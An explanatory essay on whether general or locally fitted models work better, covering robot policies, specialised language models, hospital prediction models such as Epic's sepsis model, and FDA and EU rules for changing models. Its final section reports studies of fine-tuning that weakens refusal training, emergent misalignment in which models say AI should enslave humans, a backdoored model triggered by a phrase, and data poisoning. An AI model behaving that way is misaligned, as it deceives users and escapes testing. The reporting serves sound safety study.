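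The single demonstration was essential. When Kowshik and colleagues skipped it and started with practice, the robot never succeeded, so it had nothing to learn from. Practice also failed when they replaced π0.5's visual features with those of a network trained from scratch, so pretraining was essential too. The robot used more local data than the one demonstration. On the harder real task, it also practised for five to six hours, and something had to judge whether each attempt had worked.

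The fitted policy was also narrow. On five of the tabletop tasks it succeeded 88.7% of the time, but it always failed when two objects started in each other's places. On four others, a differently shaped object reduced its success from 92.5% to 29.0%. Kowshik and colleagues could make it less sensitive to where objects started by gradually widening the range of starting positions during practice. For large displacements, this recovered most of the benefit of having 50 demonstrations.

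### Estimating the need in advance

Before paying for demonstrations, a buyer would like to know how many a robot needs. Zhang, Yakunin and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate this in *FlowEval* from a few demonstrations and no training. The policies they studied start from random numbers and adjust them step by step into a movement. FlowEval compares the direction of the first adjustment with the direction that would lead to the demonstrated movement. The closer the two are, the better the policy already fits the job.

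To test whether this predicts the value of more data, they fine-tuned policies on 17 simulated kitchen tasks with 50, 150 or 500 demonstrations each and fitted the equation

success rate = β₀ + β₁L + β₂m + β₃Lm,

where L is the logarithm of the number of demonstrations and m is the fit before training. If β₃ is positive, policies that fit well at the start gain more from extra demonstrations.

β₃ was positive (0.47) for π0.5 and negative (−5.5) for GR00T N1.5, a policy from Nvidia. Both were statistically significant, but a buyer with a third policy would not know which way to read the score. The GR00T result also covers only 50 and 150 demonstrations, because 29% of the training runs with 500 demonstrations collapsed.

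The result for π0.5 is weaker than it looks. Tasks with a high success rate have less room to improve, and when Zhang and colleagues controlled for the success rate after 50 demonstrations, β₃ fell to 0.26 and was no longer significant. They also argue that the link is specific to unfamiliar settings, because it was not significant for a version of π0.5 already trained on the simulator. But with their other measure of fit, both versions had the same estimated β₃, −0.0382, and differed only in the uncertainty of that estimate.

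FlowEval was much better at a simpler task, distinguishing settings that were in a policy's training data from those that were not. A buyer can use it to spot when some local data will be necessary. To find out how much, it is still safer to fine-tune on 50 demonstrations, then on 100, and compare the results.

### Language models for finance and medicine

Such comparisons go back further for language models, but many of the early ones were hard to interpret. *BloombergGPT* (2023) describes a model trained on 363 billion tokens of financial text as well as general text. *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) reports that BloombergGPT beat existing models on financial tasks overall and was the best of its size on general ones. But BLOOM, a general model 3.5 times as large, was better at picking out names in financial text. The models also differed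 in design and training data, so the results do not show how much the financial text contributed.

In medicine, *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (2023) argued that good prompts could achieve much of what special training does. *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2024) ran a cleaner test, comparing seven medical language models with the general models they were built from, so each pair had the same size and design. With three worked examples in the prompt, the medical version was significantly better in 12.1% of comparisons, significantly worse in 38.2%, and tied in the rest.

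*The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, 2024), an extended version with ten medical models, added questions about clinical notes. On these questions, the medical models won 26.7% of comparisons with the general models and lost 56.7%. They also did not consistently outperform the general models when both were fine-tuned for the task.

Those medical models were trained on public biomedical text, much of which was probably already in the general models' training data. In the hospital example, this is like estimating the 16 shared weights again from a smaller sample, which adds noise but no information about any particular hospital.

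Recent results in finance are slightly more favourable to specialised models. *From SEC Filings to Financial Signals* (2026) tested how well specialised and general language models forecast share returns from company filings when given the same information. It scored them by the correlation between forecasts and returns. For one return period, the specialised models' correlations were higher by 0.006 to 0.013, depending on what else the models were given. For the other, no difference was statistically reliable. General models from Alibaba's Qwen family had the best individual scores for both periods.

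The same paper compared some specialised models with Qwen models of the same size. For the first period, a finance model with 14 billion parameters did worse than its Qwen counterpart in all five tests. Two models with 8 billion parameters did better than their counterparts in all five tests for the first period, but worse in four of the five for the second.

Developers of specialised models report larger gains. *FEVO* (2025) describes a finance model with 32 billion parameters that beat much larger general models, including DeepSeek-R1, on most of its financial tests. It also beat a version trained without the extra pretraining on financial text. *Agentar-Fin-R1* (2025) reports that its two models scored better on financial tests than Qwen3 models of the same sizes. These comparisons control for size, but the developers chose the tests, and a model can improve on exam questions without becoming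 more useful to a bank.

Specialising a model need not weaken its general ability. *The Data Efficiency Frontier of Financial Foundation Models* (2025) found that further pretraining on company filings made two models better at predicting the text of filings, with almost no change on general text. The paper attributes this to how little filings differ from ordinary language, which would also explain why financial training often adds so little.

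### Where local data still pays

The gain can be much larger when the knowledge is local. *THaLLE-ThaiLLM* (2026) describes a model with 8 billion parameters, specialised in finance and Thai. It scored 5.7% higher than the general Qwen3 model of the same size on questions from the CFA exam, an international qualification for financial analysts, but 40% higher on a Thai investment exam. Some of that difference may come from better Thai rather than knowledge of Thai finance.

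Hospital records are an even clearer case, because they are private and reflect local routines. *Evaluating Pretrained Language Semantics for Structured EHR Prediction Tasks* (2026) adapted Mistral-7B, a general language model, to predict deaths and readmissions from one hospital's records. Leaving out the extra pretraining on health records lowered the AUROC on all four tasks, and freezing the language model during the final training also reduced performance. Because these versions shared a starting model, comparing them isolates the effect of adaptation better than comparing unrelated models would.

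Jiang, Sangwon and colleagues (2025) draw a similar conclusion in *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations*, from models they trained on notes from a New York health system. Wasi (2026) goes further in *Position* and argues that biomedicine needs specialised models because its risks are high. High risks are a reason to test both kinds of model carefully, but a hospital can't infer from them which kind will make fewer mistakes.

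Even where local training is worthwhile, starting from a good general model can greatly reduce the work involved. *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events* (2026) used low-rank adaptation to train gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI. A program took questions from a patient's earlier notes and answers from later ones, so nobody had to label the cases by hand. The adapted model did much better than the same model with a prompt alone and slightly better than GPT-5. A hospital could get this result without building its own language model.

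For simple jobs, a few hundred labels may be enough. *Comparing Specialised Small and General Large Language Models on Text Classification* (2024) tested eight language models on eight tasks that involved sorting texts into categories. Small fine-tuned models needed about 100 labelled texts on average to match large general ones that had no further training. Allowing for variation between training runs raised this to 200 to 300. Tasks with only two categories needed significantly more. General models have improved since then, so matching them probably takes more labels now.

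A small specialised model can also be worth having because it is cheap to run. *FinBERT2* (2025) built two small models for finding relevant financial documents, and they beat OpenAI's general search models at this task. On general collections, the larger one scored 0.752 and OpenAI's best scored 0.781. That gap would matter little to a bank that searches its own documents millions of times.

General models have largely removed the need for special training when the answers are public and the same everywhere, as with medical exam questions. They may have done the same for robots doing familiar chores in unfamiliar homes. For private records, local rules and new physical tasks, they have mostly reduced the amount of local data needed.

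### What a fair comparison holds equal

Model size is the most common confounder in these comparisons. *InvestPhilBench* (2026) reports that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat finance-adapted models on complex questions about investing, but the adapted models were also smaller. To measure what specialisation adds, a study has to compare a specialised model with the model it was adapted from, as Jeong did. But a buyer choosing between products may reasonably compare a small local model with the best general one, as long as the comparison includes the cost of building and running each.

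Both models should also have the same local information. If a company fine-tunes a model on 5,000 of its own cases, the general model should be able to look up those cases and see examples of them in its prompt. Otherwise the test measures the value of the cases, not of training on them. Both models should also get the same effort, since a developer who spends a month tuning one and an hour writing the other's prompt will usually prefer the first. Developers should not use the test cases to choose either model's settings, and those cases should come from the place of use and be more recent than the training data.

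A fair comparison also needs to include a blend of the general model and the local fit. With 100 patients, a test of only the general model and the four-weight local fit would end in a tie and leave out the blend, which does better than either.

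## What hospitals found when they compared the options

Hospitals offer the best-documented comparison of these approaches. Many want to predict the same events, such as sepsis or death, and their electronic records contain both the inputs and, eventually, the outcomes. A hospital study can cover hundreds of thousands of visits, while robot experiments often rely on a few dozen trials. Several groups have used such records to compare models imported from elsewhere, trained on pooled data, or fitted locally.

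### Epic's sepsis model

Epic Systems, an American company, sells record-keeping software to hospitals and supplies predictive models with it. In 2018 it released a sepsis model, which hundreds of US hospitals installed. Version 1 was a logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a coefficient, adds the results, and converts the sum into a score. Every hospital used the same coefficients.

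Epic reported AUROCs between 0.76 and 0.83 for this version, based on three sites. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined outside checks on 11 groups of patients and found a lower average AUROC, 0.65. Nine of the groups came from nine hospitals in one network, where the AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. It was lowest at the two hospitals where sepsis was most common, at about 12% of admissions.

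Fixed coefficients may not have been the only problem. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) note in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that version 1 used antibiotics as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so a score that rises in response comes too late to help much.

Epic released version 2 of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses gradient-boosted trees, a method that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of those before it. Epic trained it to predict sepsis as defined by Sepsis-3, which requires a suspected infection and signs of organ failure. Hospitals can retrain it on their own records.

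Wong and colleagues evaluated version 2 of the sepsis model on 227,091 visits and stays in four health systems, all of which had fine-tuned it. To compare the systems, they set each one's alert threshold so that the model caught 60% of septic patients.

| Health system | AUROC | Threshold (scores run from 0 to 100) | Share of flagged patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
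| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

Version 1 ran silently and scored between 0.65 and 0.84. Version 2 beat it at every site and threshold, but still raised many false alarms. At Michigan, it flagged about seven patients without sepsis for each patient with sepsis, and at the other sites three or four. Staff who responded to every alert would handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case that developed within 12 hours.

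Fine-tuning did not make the model equally good everywhere. Wong and colleagues think this is partly because sepsis that begins on a ward is harder to predict than sepsis that patients already have when they arrive. At Michigan, 39% of cases began in the emergency department, compared with 72% at Emory. The Michigan figure also leaves out the 30% of septic patients who met the definition in their first hour, before a blood count was available. Epic advises against relying on scores for these patients.

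A hospital should not copy another's threshold. A threshold of 14 at Michigan caught 60% of septic patients, the same share as a threshold of 37 at Emory. With Emory's threshold, Michigan would have caught far fewer.

### How much of the gain came from local training?

The upgrade changed the algorithm, the inputs, the definition of sepsis and the training site at once. All four health systems had fine-tuned version 2, so Wong and colleagues could not tell how well it would have performed without local training.

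*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) used 31,951 stays at three Boston-area hospitals to test the version without local training. That version's AUROC was 0.86, in the middle of the range for the four fine-tuned models, so much of the improvement over version 1 probably came from the new algorithm, inputs and definition.

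Mass General Brigham, another health system in the Boston area, trained version 2 on about 250,000 of its own past visits. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.89 there. That is 0.03 higher than the untuned model's AUROC. The difference could be due to local training, but the patients and scoring rules also differed.

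The choice of sepsis definition alone can make a larger difference than that. Dutta and colleagues scored the same predictions against three definitions. The AUROC was 0.89 with Sepsis-3, 0.94 with a definition based on Medicare's quality rules, and 0.85 with one the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention designed for public health statistics.

How researchers count predictions matters even more. The model issues a new score every 15 minutes, and most studies keep only each patient's highest score. Tuttle and colleagues also assessed the predictions hour by hour, checking whether sepsis followed within eight hours. The average AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.62, and only 4% of alerts were correct. Dutta and colleagues got 0.84 with the same eight-hour limit, but local training may not account for all of the 0.22 difference, because the two studies seem to have calculated AUROC differently.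 Tuttle and colleagues calculated it separately for each hour after admission and averaged the results, while Dutta and colleagues seem to have pooled all the predictions. Pooling also raises the AUROC of a model that gives new arrivals higher scores, because they are more likely to develop sepsis.

Hospitals often silence repeated alerts to reduce the burden on staff, a practice Wong and colleagues recommend. But when Tuttle and colleagues simulated silencing alerts for eight hours after the first one, the average AUROC fell to 0.53, close to chance. An early false alarm could silence the alert that would have come just before the patient developed sepsis.

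A model already in use can also affect the diagnoses it is tested against. Sepsis-3, as Wong and colleagues applied it, counts only patients whose doctors ordered a culture and antibiotics. If an alert prompts those orders, a doubtful case may be recorded as sepsis, which makes the model look more accurate. The recorded sepsis rate did not change noticeably after the four health systems switched to version 2, so the effect was probably small.

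### A COVID-19 model in four English trusts

Yang, Soltan and Clifton (2022), in *Machine learning generalizability across healthcare settings*, made a cleaner comparison in four NHS trusts, organisations that each run one or more hospitals. They kept the algorithm and the outcome the same and changed only how the model was prepared for use at a hospital. They trained small neural networks to predict from vital signs and routine blood tests whether an emergency patient had COVID-19.

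Researchers trained a separate model for each of four hospital trusts, then tested each model at the other three. They tested it unchanged, with an adjusted threshold, and after fine-tuning on half of the new trust's training data. They set the thresholds to aim for a sensitivity (the share of COVID-19 patients caught) of 85%. The table shows the average result for the three models imported to each trust.

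| | Oxford | Portsmouth | Birmingham | Bedfordshire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, imported as it stood | 0.866 | 0.869 | 0.860 | 0.915 |
| AUROC, imported and fine-tuned | 0.873 | 0.889 | 0.870 | 0.925 |
| AUROC, trained only at that trust | 0.878 | 0.902 | 0.893 | 0.902 |
| Sensitivity, imported as it stood | 75.7% | 67.2% | 71.0% | 86.2% |
| Sensitivity, threshold moved | 80.4% | 79.2% | 88.3% | 86.2% |
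| Sensitivity, fine-tuned | 81.4% | 80.1% | 86.1% | 86.2% |

In Portsmouth, the imported models caught 67 of every 100 COVID-19 patients unchanged, 79 with a new threshold and 80 after fine-tuning. A trust with nobody to retrain a network could therefore have got most of the gain in sensitivity by changing the threshold. However, a lower threshold causes more false alarms and cannot change the AUROC, which fine-tuning improved.

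Fine-tuning also came close to purely local training with half the data. It did better in Bedfordshire, as one would expect at a trust with only about 700 training patients. However, the test there included only 29 people with COVID-19, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

Yang and colleagues also trained a pooled model on data from all four trusts. Its AUROC was lower than the imported models' average at three trusts and similar in Birmingham. This is surprising because the pooled model was trained on more patients, including some from each test trust, while the imported models were trained without data from the trust where they were tested.

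The way the group prepared the data may explain this. They standardised each measurement by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. For the pooled model, they did this after merging the training data. But they standardised each trust's test data separately, because they assumed a new hospital would not have access to the original averages.

Suppose two hospitals supply equal numbers of patients. C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation, averages 20 at hospital A and 60 at hospital B, with a standard deviation of 20 at each. In the merged data, the average is 40 and the standard deviation about 28, so a reading of 60 is standardized to 0.7. When each hospital's test data are standardized separately, the same reading becomes 2 at hospital A and 0 at hospital B, so the network trained on the merged data receives inputs on different scales from the one it learned.

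This problem affected the single-trust models less, because each was trained on data from one trust, centred on that trust's own average. Separate standardisation, a mild form of local fitting that needs no diagnoses, may even have helped them at other trusts by removing differences in the average and spread of each measurement. The pooled model's poor result is therefore weak evidence against pooling.

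### Admissions from three emergency departments

Imported models did much worse in an American study. In *Prediction across healthcare settings*, Barak-Corren, Chaudhari and colleagues (2021) used data from the first hour of care in 288,962 emergency visits to predict whether staff would admit the patient. The visits were to children's hospitals in Boston and Los Angeles and to South Shore, a general hospital in Massachusetts. The table gives the AUROCs.

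| Model | Boston | Los Angeles | South Shore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only at that hospital | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Trained on all three | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Inputs chosen elsewhere, trained locally | 0.87–0.88 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Imported from Boston | – | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Imported from Los Angeles | 0.62 | – | 0.65 |
| Imported from South Shore | 0.64 | 0.62 | – |

Models with some local training scored between 0.87 and 0.93 (the paper's discussion gives 0.94), and imported models scored between 0.62 and 0.85. The average loss was much smaller in the German hospitals that Sun and colleagues studied, at about 0.08.

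Admission depends partly on local habit, which makes it hard to predict elsewhere. The hospitals admitted 19%, 8% and 27% of their patients. In earlier work at one hospital, the group found that an order for a calcium test predicted admission, because staff there included calcium in a routine set of tests for the sickest patients. At another, a recorded height predicted admission, because staff rarely measured height except before chemotherapy or in patients with severe eating disorders. The models also used postcodes and which members of staff were involved, which are of little use in another city.

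Barak-Corren and colleagues point out that the model lost less performance when it moved from one children's hospital to another, but this was true only from Boston to Los Angeles. In the other direction the AUROC was 0.62, no better than for models from the general hospital. Having similar patients is evidently not enough for a model to transfer well. Boston Children's takes referrals from across the country, so its records may cover the patterns that matter in Los Angeles better than the Los Angeles records cover those that matter in Boston.

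The pooled model matched the local ones, but the group trained it on 70% of the visits at each hospital and tested it on the rest. Decision trees can use a patient's age or other details to infer which hospital the patient is probably in, then apply that hospital's pattern, so the pooled model may have worked like three local models combined. Its success at these hospitals is weak evidence of how well it would do at a fourth.

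### Seven hospitals in Toronto

*Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) compared more ways of combining data from hospitals. The study used records of 143,049 patients on general medical wards at seven Toronto hospitals, five academic and two community. Its model estimated each day whether a patient would die in hospital within the next two weeks.

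Training on all seven hospitals raised the AUROC by an average of 0.04 at both academic and community hospitals. Training only on the two community hospitals raised it by 0.05 there. The extra 0.01 is well within the variation that Subasri and colleagues report, so it's weak evidence for leaving out the academic hospitals.

Fine-tuning a model trained on hospitals of one type improved performance everywhere except at hospital 2. Leaving out the data from hospital 3 produced the best model for hospital 2. These two hospitals differed most in their share of patients in one diagnostic group, mainly people receiving palliative care, for whom the model was least accurate. Using more data from community hospitals in fine-tuning made the results progressively worse at the academic hospitals.

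As with Boston and Los Angeles, transfer worked better in one direction. Models trained at academic hospitals worked at community hospitals, but models trained at community hospitals did not work at academic ones. This may be because academic hospitals see most of the kinds of patients that community hospitals see, as well as others.

Subasri and colleagues then tested whether a model should keep changing after release. They simulated its use from March 2019 to August 2020, which included the first wave of COVID-19. A detector compared the model's outputs for patients in the last 14 days with those for earlier patients, and triggered an update when the difference was too large to be due to chance. The detector doesn't need outcomes, so it can respond before the hospital knows which patients died. Updating the model requires outcomes, and the best version used those from the previous 60 days.

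Updating the model when drift was detected worked better than updating it at fixed intervals or freezing it. Longer training at each update made the model forget older patterns, as happened with Zhao's simulated walker. The group also tried to find the best settings for the update window, the detector's sensitivity and the length of training. They seem to have chosen these settings on the same 18 months they used for the comparison, which would overstate the updated model's performance.

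The size of the benefit is unclear. The paper gives an average AUROC gain of 0.44 over the frozen model during the pandemic. Since the maximum is 1, the frozen model would have had to score 0.56 or less, close to chance. Yet the paper reports AUROCs between 0.75 and 0.87 for the original model in different diagnostic groups. The reported gain is also more than ten times the gain from training on all seven hospitals. It may be a misprint, so only the direction of the result is safe to use.

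The detector also found no shift in the model's outputs after two of the hospitals switched to high-sensitivity troponin tests in 2015. The new tests may not have affected the predictions much, or they may have caused a kind of shift that no detector can find without outcome data.

### When more hospitals make a model worse

In *The Data Addition Dilemma*, Shen, Raji and Chen (2024) show that adding sources of medical data sometimes lowers accuracy overall and in the worst-served group of patients. They attribute this to a trade-off between the benefit of more examples and the damage from distribution shift, and suggest measuring how different a source is before adding it.

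A small calculation shows how the trade-off works. Suppose a hospital with 100 patients estimates one weight of a linear model, as in the earlier invented example, so the expected squared error is 1/100. It then adds m patients from a second hospital, where the true weight differs by δ, and fits one weight to everybody. The expected squared error becomes

1/(100 + m) + (mδ/(100 + m))².

The first term is noise, which shrinks with more patients. The second is the error from fitting the wrong hospital, which grows.

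| Patients added | Error if δ = 0.1 | Error if δ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| 25 | 0.0084 | 0.0096 |
| 100 | 0.0075 | 0.0150 |
| 900 | 0.0091 | 0.0334 |

With the smaller difference, adding 100 outside patients helps more than adding 900, but with the larger one, even 100 do harm. The same outside data can also help a small hospital and harm a large one. A hospital that already has 1,000 patients has an error of only 0.001, and adding another 1,000 with δ = 0.1 would triple it.

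*When More is Less* (2023) found that adding training data from a second hospital lowered accuracy for the worst-served group in 43% of cases, even though the model was tested on data from that second hospital. The paper attributes this to spurious correlations, which are associations that help prediction in the training data but have nothing to do with the disease.

Suppose that 5% of patients at hospital A and 30% at hospital B have pneumonia, and that the hospitals' X-ray machines leave different marks on the image. A model trained on images from both hospitals can use the mark to identify the hospital. For two otherwise identical images, it will estimate the odds of pneumonia to be about eight times higher at hospital B. This improves its average accuracy because the rates do differ, but it will miss more of the sick patients at hospital A and raise more false alarms at hospital B. At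 a third hospital with the same machine as hospital B and little pneumonia, it could do badly overall.

### Why the results on pooling differ

Pooling matched or outperformed the alternatives in some of these studies and did worse in others. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the pooled models' data. In the emergency study, the model had detailed inputs and many patients from each hospital, so it could learn the local patterns. In the English study, the training and test data were on different scales.

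In *Data-driven prediction of continuous renal replacement therapy survival*, Zamanzadeh, Feng and colleagues (2024) predicted which patients at two Los Angeles hospital systems would survive a gentle form of dialysis for the very ill. A model trained at UCLA had an AUROC of 0.835 there but 0.633 at Cedars-Sinai. A pooled model did much better at Cedars-Sinai, scoring 0.796, but it scored 0.770 at UCLA, where pooling seems to have hurt performance. The pooled model used only inputs that were available in all the groups of patients, so the lower score at UCLA may have come from leaving out useful measurements and not from mixing the patients.

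These studies also do little to test the case for general models. The imported models in the English and emergency studies were each trained at a single trust or hospital, so their failures show the danger of training in one place, which supporters of varied training would expect. In the English, emergency and dialysis studies, the pooled models were trained on data from only two to four hospital organisations, and the researchers tested them on patients from those same organisations. None of these three studies trained a model on dozens of hospitals and then tried it at a new one. The closest test is Tuttle and colleagues' check of Epic's untuned version 2, whose original training data came from three health systems.

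### What a decisive trial would look like

A decisive trial would need many hospitals, because the question is how the methods compare across hospitals. Suppose the gain from local fitting varies between hospitals with a standard deviation of 0.03 in AUROC. With four hospitals, the standard error of the average gain is 0.015, so a true gain of 0.02 could easily be mistaken for chance. With 36 hospitals, the standard error falls to 0.005, and the same gain would be easy to detect.

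Researchers could train a general model on 40 hospitals and test it on another 36. Each test hospital would run several versions silently on the same future patients: the general model unchanged, the same model with a new threshold, versions fine-tuned on 100, 500 and 2,000 local patients, and a purely local model. Another version would keep updating, to test whether its advantage grows over the following years. All versions should use the same algorithm, inputs and outcome definition. Adding a locally trained logistic regression would help determine how much of Epic's improvement came from the new algorithm.

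The researchers should prepare the data using only what a new hospital would have on the first day. Doctors who don't know the scores should review a sample of records, so that the definition of sepsis doesn't depend entirely on what staff happened to order. The researchers should report results for each hospital, including how many septic patients each version catches for the same number of alerts.

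Even then, the trial would show only which version predicts best. Wong and colleagues did not set out to measure whether version 2 saved lives. The last stage would therefore randomly assign hospitals to receive alerts from either the general or the locally fitted model, and compare how soon patients are treated and how many die. This would not require any hospital to go without an alert system.

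## Can a model that differs by site, or keeps changing, still be checked?

A test result applies only to the version of the model that was tested. If a hospital fine-tunes its sepsis model in March, its February test results are for a model it no longer uses. Supporters of a frozen general model see this as a serious objection to both local fitting and learning in use. A hundred local models that change every quarter need four hundred thorough sets of tests a year, compared with one set in total for a single frozen model.

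Even after a general model has been thoroughly tested, a hospital may know little about how well it works on its own patients. Version 1 of Epic's sepsis model, for example, did well in the company's own tests but little better than chance at one hospital.

### Counting the tests

Suppose a vendor supplies a model to 100 hospitals. Each hospital tests the model on its own patients whenever it receives a new version, and at least once a year because its patients change.

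| Arrangement | Versions a year | Local tests a year |
|---|---|---|
| One general model, frozen | 1 | 100 |
| One general model, updated quarterly | 4 | 400 |
| A separate model for each hospital, frozen | 100 | 100 |
| A separate model for each hospital, updated quarterly | 400 | 400 |

The number of local tests depends on how often the model changes, not on whether the hospitals share it. But local fitting requires more work for tests that don't depend on the place, such as whether the software handles a missing blood count, because somebody has to repeat them for every version.

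Small hospitals also see too few septic patients in a quarter for a reliable test of every update.

A vendor can also test the procedure that produces the versions. Suppose the vendor has made 400 updates by the same method, and later checks found that none of them did harm. If each update independently had a probability p of doing harm, the chance that all 400 were harmless would be (1 − p)^400. That falls below 5% when p exceeds about 0.75%, so the vendor can be fairly confident that the true probability is lower.

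But this is evidence about the next update only if its data resemble the earlier data, an assumption that also limits an ordinary held-out test. The updates also may not be independent, since a pandemic could spoil a hundred of them in the same month.

When a system learns continuously, the only option is to test the procedure that updates the model. A drone that revises its estimate of the wind 50 times a second goes through 30,000 sets of coefficients in a ten-minute flight, and nobody can test each set before the drone uses it.

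### Approving changes in advance

American law already allows this kind of approval for medical devices. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally requires a new application before a manufacturer makes a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. A December 2022 law lets the agency approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device, so that the manufacturer can make the planned changes without applying again. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) contains the FDA's current advice on writing one.

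A plan has three parts. The manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, explains how it will develop, test and release them, and assesses their benefits and risks. The manufacturer must set the pass marks in advance. According to the FDA's December 2024 edition, a plan can cover both manual and automatic updates.

For example, the maker of a sepsis model might plan to retrain it every quarter using the same inputs, and to release a new version only if that version caught at least as many septic patients with the same number of alerts. Adding a new input or releasing a version that failed this test would fall outside the plan and would probably need a new application. A device that departs from its plan is generally "adulterated and misbranded" in law, and the FDA can take measures that include seizing it.

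Manufacturers often get a device approved by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If the older device has changed under a plan, they must compare the new device with the version from before those changes. This keeps a change the agency never reviewed individually from becoming the standard for another company's product.

A plan can include changes made for a single site or patient, as long as they stay within the device's intended use, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*. But the FDA also recommends that test data generally come from several sites other than those that supplied the training data. That is good advice for a general model, but a model fitted to hospital B should be tested on hospital B's later patients, because its success elsewhere matters little. A manufacturer that wants to fit its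 model locally would presumably have to write such a test into the plan.

The FDA also recommends that manufacturers state in the labelling that the device has a plan and that updates may change its performance. As changes take effect, manufacturers should update the labelling to describe the changes, the supporting data and the device's current performance. A hospital needs this information to know when to repeat its own tests.

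### The European rules

The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk systems, which include software for hiring and some medical devices. The provider, usually the developer, must carry out or obtain a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the act's requirements. *Article 43* requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, even if the system stays with its current user. However, changes to a system that continues to learn do not count as substantial if the provider specified them in advance and documented them at the first assessment.

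The European Commission's *Recital 128* explains that the provider must also have assessed these changes in advance. The provider cannot assess weights that do not exist yet, so it will probably have to assess the learning procedure and set limits on the results. A planned quarterly retraining by engineers could also qualify for the exemption, even though the exemption mentions only systems that adapt automatically, because Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as one that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment.

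Under *Article 15*, also in the European Commission's edition, developers of systems that continue to learn must reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. The sepsis model whose alerts changed the records used to retrain it shows why this rule is needed. The article also requires, where appropriate, measures against data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with training data.

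In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duties in Article 15, along with most other high-risk duties. These duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The regulation did not change the rules on learning systems in Articles 3(23), 15(4) and 43(4). It also did not postpone Article 43, but there is little to assess under that article until the other duties apply.

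Systems on the market before those dates are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The exemption gives providers a reason to leave an older model unchanged, even when an update would make it safer.

A hospital that fine-tunes a purchased model could also take on the vendor's legal duties, because anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider. Under the 2026 regulation, the original vendor must then supply documentation, describe known failures and give access for testing. The EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on what counts as substantial in June 2026, according to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the think tank CERRE.

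The assessment may also be less independent than an FDA review. Under Article 43, providers assess their own systems for most of the listed uses, so a company could both write the plan for its model's changes and decide that the plan is adequate.

Aviation is more restrictive. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 concept paper on machine learning covers models that developers train before approval and then freeze, but not models that learn in operation. It is less clear how the paper would apply to a drone like Neural-Fly, whose network is frozen but whose 12 coefficients change in flight. The AI Act mostly does not apply directly to aircraft. But under the European Union's 2026 regulation, the Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes new aviation rules, so those rules should eventually address feedback loops too.

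### What local fitting can undo

Fine-tuning a language model for one task can also change how it behaves in others. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests, and a company that fine-tunes one on its own documents may weaken this training without noticing.

Qi, Zeng and colleagues demonstrated this in 2023 in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, then one of OpenAI's main models, on Alpaca, an ordinary set of harmless instructions and answers. They then gave it 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 rate the answers. The share rated most harmful rose from 5.5% before fine-tuning to 31.8% after. For a small Llama 2 model from Meta, it rose from 0.3% to 16.1%. The models are old, but the experiment shows that fine-tuning can make a model less safe even when the user doing it means no harm.

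In 2025, Betley, Tan and colleagues found an effect they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user, then asked it questions unrelated to code. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers, such as saying that AI should enslave humans, about 20% of the time, while the original model never did. The rate was much lower on a broader set of questions, so the 20% figure doesn't estimate how often such a model would misbehave in ordinary use.

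When the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the fine-tuned model did not become misaligned, so the flawed code alone does not explain the result. The misaligned model apparently learned something about the kind of assistant that would deceive its users. *Nature* published the work in January 2026. Some models gave misaligned answers in up to half of cases.

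In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced the effect by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous suggestions about sport. The models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time. A single rank-one addition to a weight matrix was enough to produce the effect. For a matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, that means 2,000 trainable numbers. A regulator therefore cannot treat an update as minor just because it has few trainable numbers.

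These training sets consisted of deliberately bad examples, whereas a company's own data will usually contain only some bad examples. The damage may also be easy to repair. OpenAI researchers reported in 2025 that training on a few hundred good examples restored a misaligned model's behaviour. But the company has to notice the problem first, and a test limited to the new task won't reveal it, so the company needs to repeat the original model's safety tests after each round of fine-tuning.

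A model can pass these tests and still be unsafe. Betley and colleagues trained one model that gave misaligned answers only when a particular phrase appeared in the input, so testing it without the phrase would not have revealed the problem.

### Whoever supplies the data can steer the model

When a system learns in use, the people whose data it learns from have some control over its behaviour, and a few of them may want to change it. For example, if a code editor learns from accepted suggestions, one person with many accounts could make a bad suggestion look popular.

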